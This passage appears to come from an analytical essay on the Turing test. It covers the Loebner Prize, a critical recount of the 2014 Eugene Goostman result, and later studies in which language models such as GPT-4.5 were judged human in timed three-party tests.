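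There is also a case for holding the event, even though Turing never planned one, because it exposed questions that his paper leaves open. Epstein describes almost two years of meetings about them in his chapter of the volume he edited with colleagues. One question was how to make sure that the confederates were equally convincing if several programs competed, each against its own confederate. Another was how many verdicts would show that a program was indistinguishable from a person. In the volume's foreword, written long after he resigned, Dennett called the contest a "dumbed down version" of Turing's test but credited it with "important and unanticipated observations". One surprise was the confederate effect, which Clay experienced at the first contest. Such observations help people design better tests, which was Loebner's stated purpose, even if they do little to improve the programs.

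### Where the airfoil came from

Shieber predicted that progress would come from many small results outside the contest, and that some of them might lead to a dramatic demonstration "at an unpredictable time in the future". Something like this happened when language models, which learn from huge amounts of text instead of following scripts, passed versions of the test, as *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) records. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind these models, in 2017 for machine translation. They did not use the keywords, templates and lists of answers that won Loebner Prizes. Mitsuku won the last contest, in 2019, with handwritten rules.

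MegaHAL, which Hutchens submitted in 1996 alongside the winning HeX, was the entry that most resembled a modern language model. It was the part of HeX that generated sentences word by word, entered as a separate program. Hutchens trained it partly on transcripts of earlier Loebner contests, and it also learnt from thousands of people who talked to it online. But he took the method from work the mathematician Claude Shannon published in the 1940s, and he wrote his first version before he heard of the contest. He entered MegaHAL for fun and expected it to come last. The idea came from outside the contest, and the prize gave him little reason to develop it.

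Shieber was less successful in predicting what kind of work would matter. He called for basic research into intelligent behaviour and thought that narrow tests mostly rewarded engineering tricks. Yet "Attention Is All You Need" showed the transformer's value on test sets from an annual translation competition, and many later gains came from using more data and computing power. A yearly contest could help if the task was right. In translation, a slightly better system usually got a slightly better score. The Loebner Prize was a less reliable measure of progress, because a program that understood slightly more English could still lose to one with better jokes.

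## Did Eugene Goostman pass the Turing test in 2014?

Eugene Goostman met the organisers' 30% mark only because they counted "unsure" verdicts in its favour, and it would have missed the mark with one fewer favourable verdict. It fell far short of the indistinguishability standard. Anyone can check both results, because the organisers published their counts and all ten conversations in which a judge failed to identify the program.

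### The event at the Royal Society

Warwick and Shah held the contest on 6 and 7 June 2014. The second day was the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death. Thirty judges each took part in five three-party tests of five minutes, with a hidden program and a hidden human in each test. Every judge met all five programs, one per test, and a different human each time. That made 150 tests, thirty for each program. After each test, the judge marked each hidden party as human, machine or unsure.

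The judges knew that every pair consisted of one human and one machine. They could ask about anything, as long as they were courteous. Warwick and Shah (2016) report in *The importance of a human viewpoint on computer natural language capabilities* that the organisers had also warned the judges that some of the humans might be children or non-native speakers of English, which made a character like Eugene more believable. The panel included a Fellow of the Royal Society, a professor of AI and two actors.

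The organisers asked the hidden humans to be themselves but not to give away personal information, and offered them no reward for seeming human. This probably made them weaker opponents. Brian Christian had done well as a Loebner confederate by filling his replies with personal details.

Vladimir Veselov and Eugene Demchenko had created Eugene in 2001. Veselov explained the choice of a 13-year-old in the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014). The boy could claim to know anything, but "his age also makes it perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything". At the organisers' previous contest, at Bletchley Park in 2012, Eugene had scored 29%. This time it scored 33%, as Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Can machines think?*, report along with the other programs' results:

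| Program | Tests in which the judge did not call it a machine | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Eugene Goostman | 10 of 30 | 33% |
| Elbot | 8 of 30 | 27% |
| JFred | 6 of 30 | 20% |
| Ultra Hal | 4 of 30 | 13% |
| Cleverbot | 2 of 30 | 7% |

The university announced that Eugene had convinced 33% of the judges that it was human, and that no computer had passed the test before. Its statement first called Eugene a supercomputer, but the university later corrected this to "computer programme".

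### The ten conversations

Six of the ten judges called Eugene human, and the other four were unsure. One of the six, an actress and writer, asked what it had eaten for breakfast. Eugene's reply called this "such a provocative question", gave no answer and asked about her job. Later she wrote that she was very calm and asked "are you?" Eugene replied that she should not bother it with the fact that "you are very calm . . . are mine". The program had apparently swapped the pronouns in her message, as ELIZA did, and garbled the result. She still judged Eugene to be human, and she judged the hidden woman who had told her about some bad exam results to be a machine.

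Another judge opened with "greeting!" and Eugene answered, "Calm down, please." When the judge mentioned working in a curry stall, Eugene asked the judge not to shout. The exclamation marks in both messages presumably triggered these replies. But the judge apologised after the first reply, later asked Eugene to be more relaxed, and ended up unsure whether Eugene was human.

Warwick and Shah think Eugene did well because it took control of the conversation by asking questions. In all ten of these conversations, it asked where the judge came from. Since each judge talked to Eugene only once, none could notice that it asked everyone else too. The organisers also found many of the hidden humans dull by comparison.

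Some judges put their best questions to the hidden human instead of to Eugene. One asked a woman how many left hands she had, and she replied, "The same as right hands, and how about you?" The judge called her a machine and gave her 20 out of 100 for human-like conversation. Eugene opened its conversation with the same judge by passing on greetings from its guinea pig. The judge never asked it the question about hands and was unsure whether it was human. Another judge asked a hidden woman why drownings rise along with ice-cream sales, but gave Eugene a pun about a car that stopped with a jerk, and judged both to be human.

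Other judges found it easier to tell the programs from the humans. In Communications of the ACM, Bennie Mols, a science writer on the panel, describes asking one of the programs about the situation in Ukraine. It replied that it would get back to him the next day, and later said that its "makers" were worried about letting it send e-mails.

### Recounting the verdicts

By the university's own definition, a program passes if judges mistake it for a human more than 30% of the time. Only six of the thirty judges (20%) mistook Eugene for a human. The organisers reach 33% by also counting judges who were unsure, because those judges did not make what Turing called "the right identification". This is a reasonable reading of Turing's sentence, but it does not mean that Eugene convinced a third of the judges that it was human.

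Counting "unsure" as a success can also reward a program for doing nothing. In one of Cleverbot's tests, a technical fault kept it silent for the whole conversation, and the judge's verdict was "unsure". Warwick and Shah acknowledge that a machine could pass this way even if it were switched off. No judge called Cleverbot human, so both of its successes were "unsure" verdicts.

Three other judges recognised Eugene as a machine but failed to identify the hidden human. Under some readings of "right identification", those tests would also count and raise Eugene's score to 43%, but Warwick and Shah preferred the stricter count.

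The following calculations use the organisers' counts but are not the organisers' own. Nine misidentifications out of thirty would have been exactly 30%, so one different verdict would have left Eugene short of "more than 30%". (Warwick and Shah later wrote "30 % or more", which would make nine enough.) A program that fools 30% of judges in the long run would fool ten or more out of thirty about 41% of the time. Eugene's ten out of thirty is compatible with a long-run rate of about 19% to 51%, using the usual 95% interval.

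Eugene was also one of five programs, any of which could have reached the mark. Together they avoided identification in 30 of the 150 tests, or 20%. If each program's true rate had been 20%, at least one would still have reached ten successes in about 27% of such contests. The result is therefore weak evidence that Eugene could reach the mark regularly or that it had improved since 2012.

The count also leaves out the comparison between machine and human that is central to a three-party test. Three judges rated Eugene as more human than the person it was compared with, seven gave both the same verdict, and twenty rated the person higher. If each tie counts as half a success, Eugene won 6.5 of 30 comparisons, or about 22%. Even if all seven ties counted as wins, it would have won ten, well short of half.

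### The critics and the organisers

Shieber, Scott Aaronson and Murray Shanahan objected that Turing never set 30% as a pass mark, but the organisers stood by their reading of his forecast. According to Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, Shanahan, a professor there, added that PARRY had already done as well in 1972. This comparison is too generous to PARRY, because its judges only read transcripts.

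The conversations were also very short. The five minutes covered both hidden parties, and one judge told Shieber that this left time for only four or five exchanges with each. The published transcripts are close to that estimate. In the ten conversations that Eugene won, judges sent it between four and nine messages, about six on average. Warwick and Shah reply that Turing specified five minutes, though they accept that he may have meant five minutes with each party. They also concede that it would be extremely difficult for a program to fool anyone for twenty minutes. So the five-minute limit, though based on Turing's forecast, also suited what chatbots could do in 2014.

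The inventor Ray Kurzweil had bet $20,000 that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and people were congratulating him on winning. In *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test* (2014), Kurzweil calls the announcement premature and argues that playing a child with imperfect English is "effectively a restriction" on a supposedly unrestricted test. Shieber saw the character as a repeat of PARRY's finesse.

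The organisers reply that a program imitating a human needs some character, and that Eugene seldom revealed that it was supposed to be 13. The verdicts partly support them, since only two of the six judges who called Eugene human thought it was a teenager. But four thought it was a non-native speaker, so that part of the disguise was probably more useful than the age. No rule in Turing's paper forbids such a character, but using one makes the test easier because judges may put a senseless answer down to poor English.

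Other critics tried the program themselves. In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, theoretical computer scientist Aaronson asked the online version whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger. Eugene said it couldn't "make a choice right now". When Aaronson asked how many legs a camel has, it answered, "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" It gave the same answer for an ant. Aaronson pointed out that he had known how many legs camels have when he was 13, the age Eugene was supposed to be.

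Warwick and Shah object that someone who chats with a known bot and then declares it a bot has not taken the Turing test. They also argue that an online version may have little in common with the program that competed. The first point is correct, but Aaronson was showing which questions expose the program, and the judges were free to ask the same ones. The second point is weaker, because the transcripts show that the two versions shared at least some templates. At the Royal Society, a judge claimed to live in "a prison of abstractions", and Eugene replied, "Tell me more about Prison. I like to learn about different places!" When Kurzweil said he lived in the capital of the country that built the Great Wall, the online version gave the same reply with "Capital" in place of "Prison".

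The organisers argue that critics overrate themselves, and cite their 2008 contest at the University of Reading, held together with that year's Loebner Prize. An Oxford philosophy professor and his students took part in nine tests and then wrote in a journal that the machines had been easy to spot. According to Warwick and Shah, they had identified the hidden parties correctly in only five of the nine. This is the organisers' account, and nine tests are very few. The 2008 design also included some pairs of two humans or two machines (Shah, 2016, *The Turing test is more than mere theatre*), so judges could go wrong in more ways than in 2014. Still, if the count is right, these judges were much too confident. One of the judges who called Eugene human in 2014 was a robotics expert.

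The organisers, Warwick and Shah, write that a program such as Eugene would be unlikely to fool 30% of a jury of twelve computer scientists or other experts. They argue that this doesn't matter, because Turing wanted jurors who were not experts on machines.

Much of the dispute was about what a pass would mean. Shanahan argued that the test could not have been passed because human-level AI was still a long way off. Warwick and Shah called him "just plain wrong" and said that passing has no connection with human-like intelligence. Their reply answers Shanahan, but it makes the achievement much smaller than the "historic milestone" in the university's announcement. Veselov was modest from the start. Aaronson quotes him as saying that the contest's conditions had made things simpler and that the result was "No scientific breakthrough, but lots of media noise".

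### Was Eugene the first?

If fooling 30% of judges is enough to pass, Eugene was not the first program to do so. Weintraub's PC Therapist fooled five of ten judges in 1991. Warwick anticipated this comparison in the university's announcement, arguing that a true Turing test does not fix the topics in advance, as the 1991 contest did.

It doesn't obviously rule out Cleverbot, a program by Rollo Carpenter that reuses things people have typed to it. At a 2011 event in Guwahati, India, 59% of 1,334 verdicts on Cleverbot were "human". Real people got 63%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer program passes Turing test* (2014), which says the conversations lasted four minutes. The newspaper implies that 1,334 people each chatted with the program, but Shah refers to 1,334 votes, which may have come from fewer conversations.

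The two percentages add up to more than 100, so the voters were not picking one human out of each pair, an important difference from the comparison Turing described in 1950. In 2014, when judges saw a program and a human side by side, Cleverbot scored 7% and no judge called it human. The program and the judges may also have differed between the two tests, and the fault that silenced Cleverbot hurt its score, but a drop that large suggests that the format matters a great deal.

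The claim that Eugene was first therefore depends on a narrow definition. Eugene may have been the first program to meet the 30% mark in unrestricted, five-minute, three-party tests that counted "unsure" as a success. In their report, Warwick and Shah say more cautiously that this was the first time a machine had broken the barrier "in our studies".

### Controlled tests since 2014

Eleven years later, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported much stronger results for a different kind of program. Judges questioned a human and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the human. They chose OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. They chose ELIZA, which the researchers included to check that judges could spot a weak program, 23% of the time.

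The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), describes 1,023 games with psychology undergraduates and people recruited online. GPT-4.5 beat the real human significantly more often than chance in both groups. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B scored 56% overall with the same character.

The character was a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without this persona, GPT-4.5's score fell to 36% and LLaMa's to 38%. As with Eugene's persona, judges knew what kind of person to expect, and short answers are plausible from a shy young person. But a persona alone couldn't have produced these scores, because Eugene had one too and most judges still preferred its human rival.

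Eugene's rescored 22% is almost the same as ELIZA's 23%, but the comparison is only rough. The 2014 judges could call both parties human or both machines, so Eugene's score depends on how these ties are counted. The two tests also drew their judges and hidden humans from different groups, and nobody tested Eugene and ELIZA side by side. Still, the figures suggest that 20% to 30% is an unimpressive score in a five-minute test. A program from the 1960s can get it, partly because some judges make mistakes or guess.

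Shieber's complaint about short conversations also applies here. The typical five-minute game contained eight messages from both sides combined, so these judges had even fewer exchanges than those who met Eugene. Jones and Bergen therefore ran another 396 games of fifteen minutes each, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that GPT-5 scored 59%, LLaMa scored 56% again, and ELIZA dropped to 17%. The extra time seems to have hurt the scripted program more than the language models.

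A Finnish experiment used longer games, though not more questions. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had 36 judges question a human and ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. The researchers had predicted that the judges would spot the model, partly because everyday Finnish differs so much from the written language. They also had the model write its own instructions, so that its success wouldn't depend on a character a researcher had invented.

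Seventeen final verdicts were correct and sixteen were wrong. The researchers counted the other three as undecided because the judges had marked themselves as uncertain. Judges often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and when they relied on language they were wrong more often than right. The sample is about as small as the one in 2014, so the result is compatible with judges being right almost two times in three. The long games had a median of only five questions, because each participant had to answer someone else's questions while judging.
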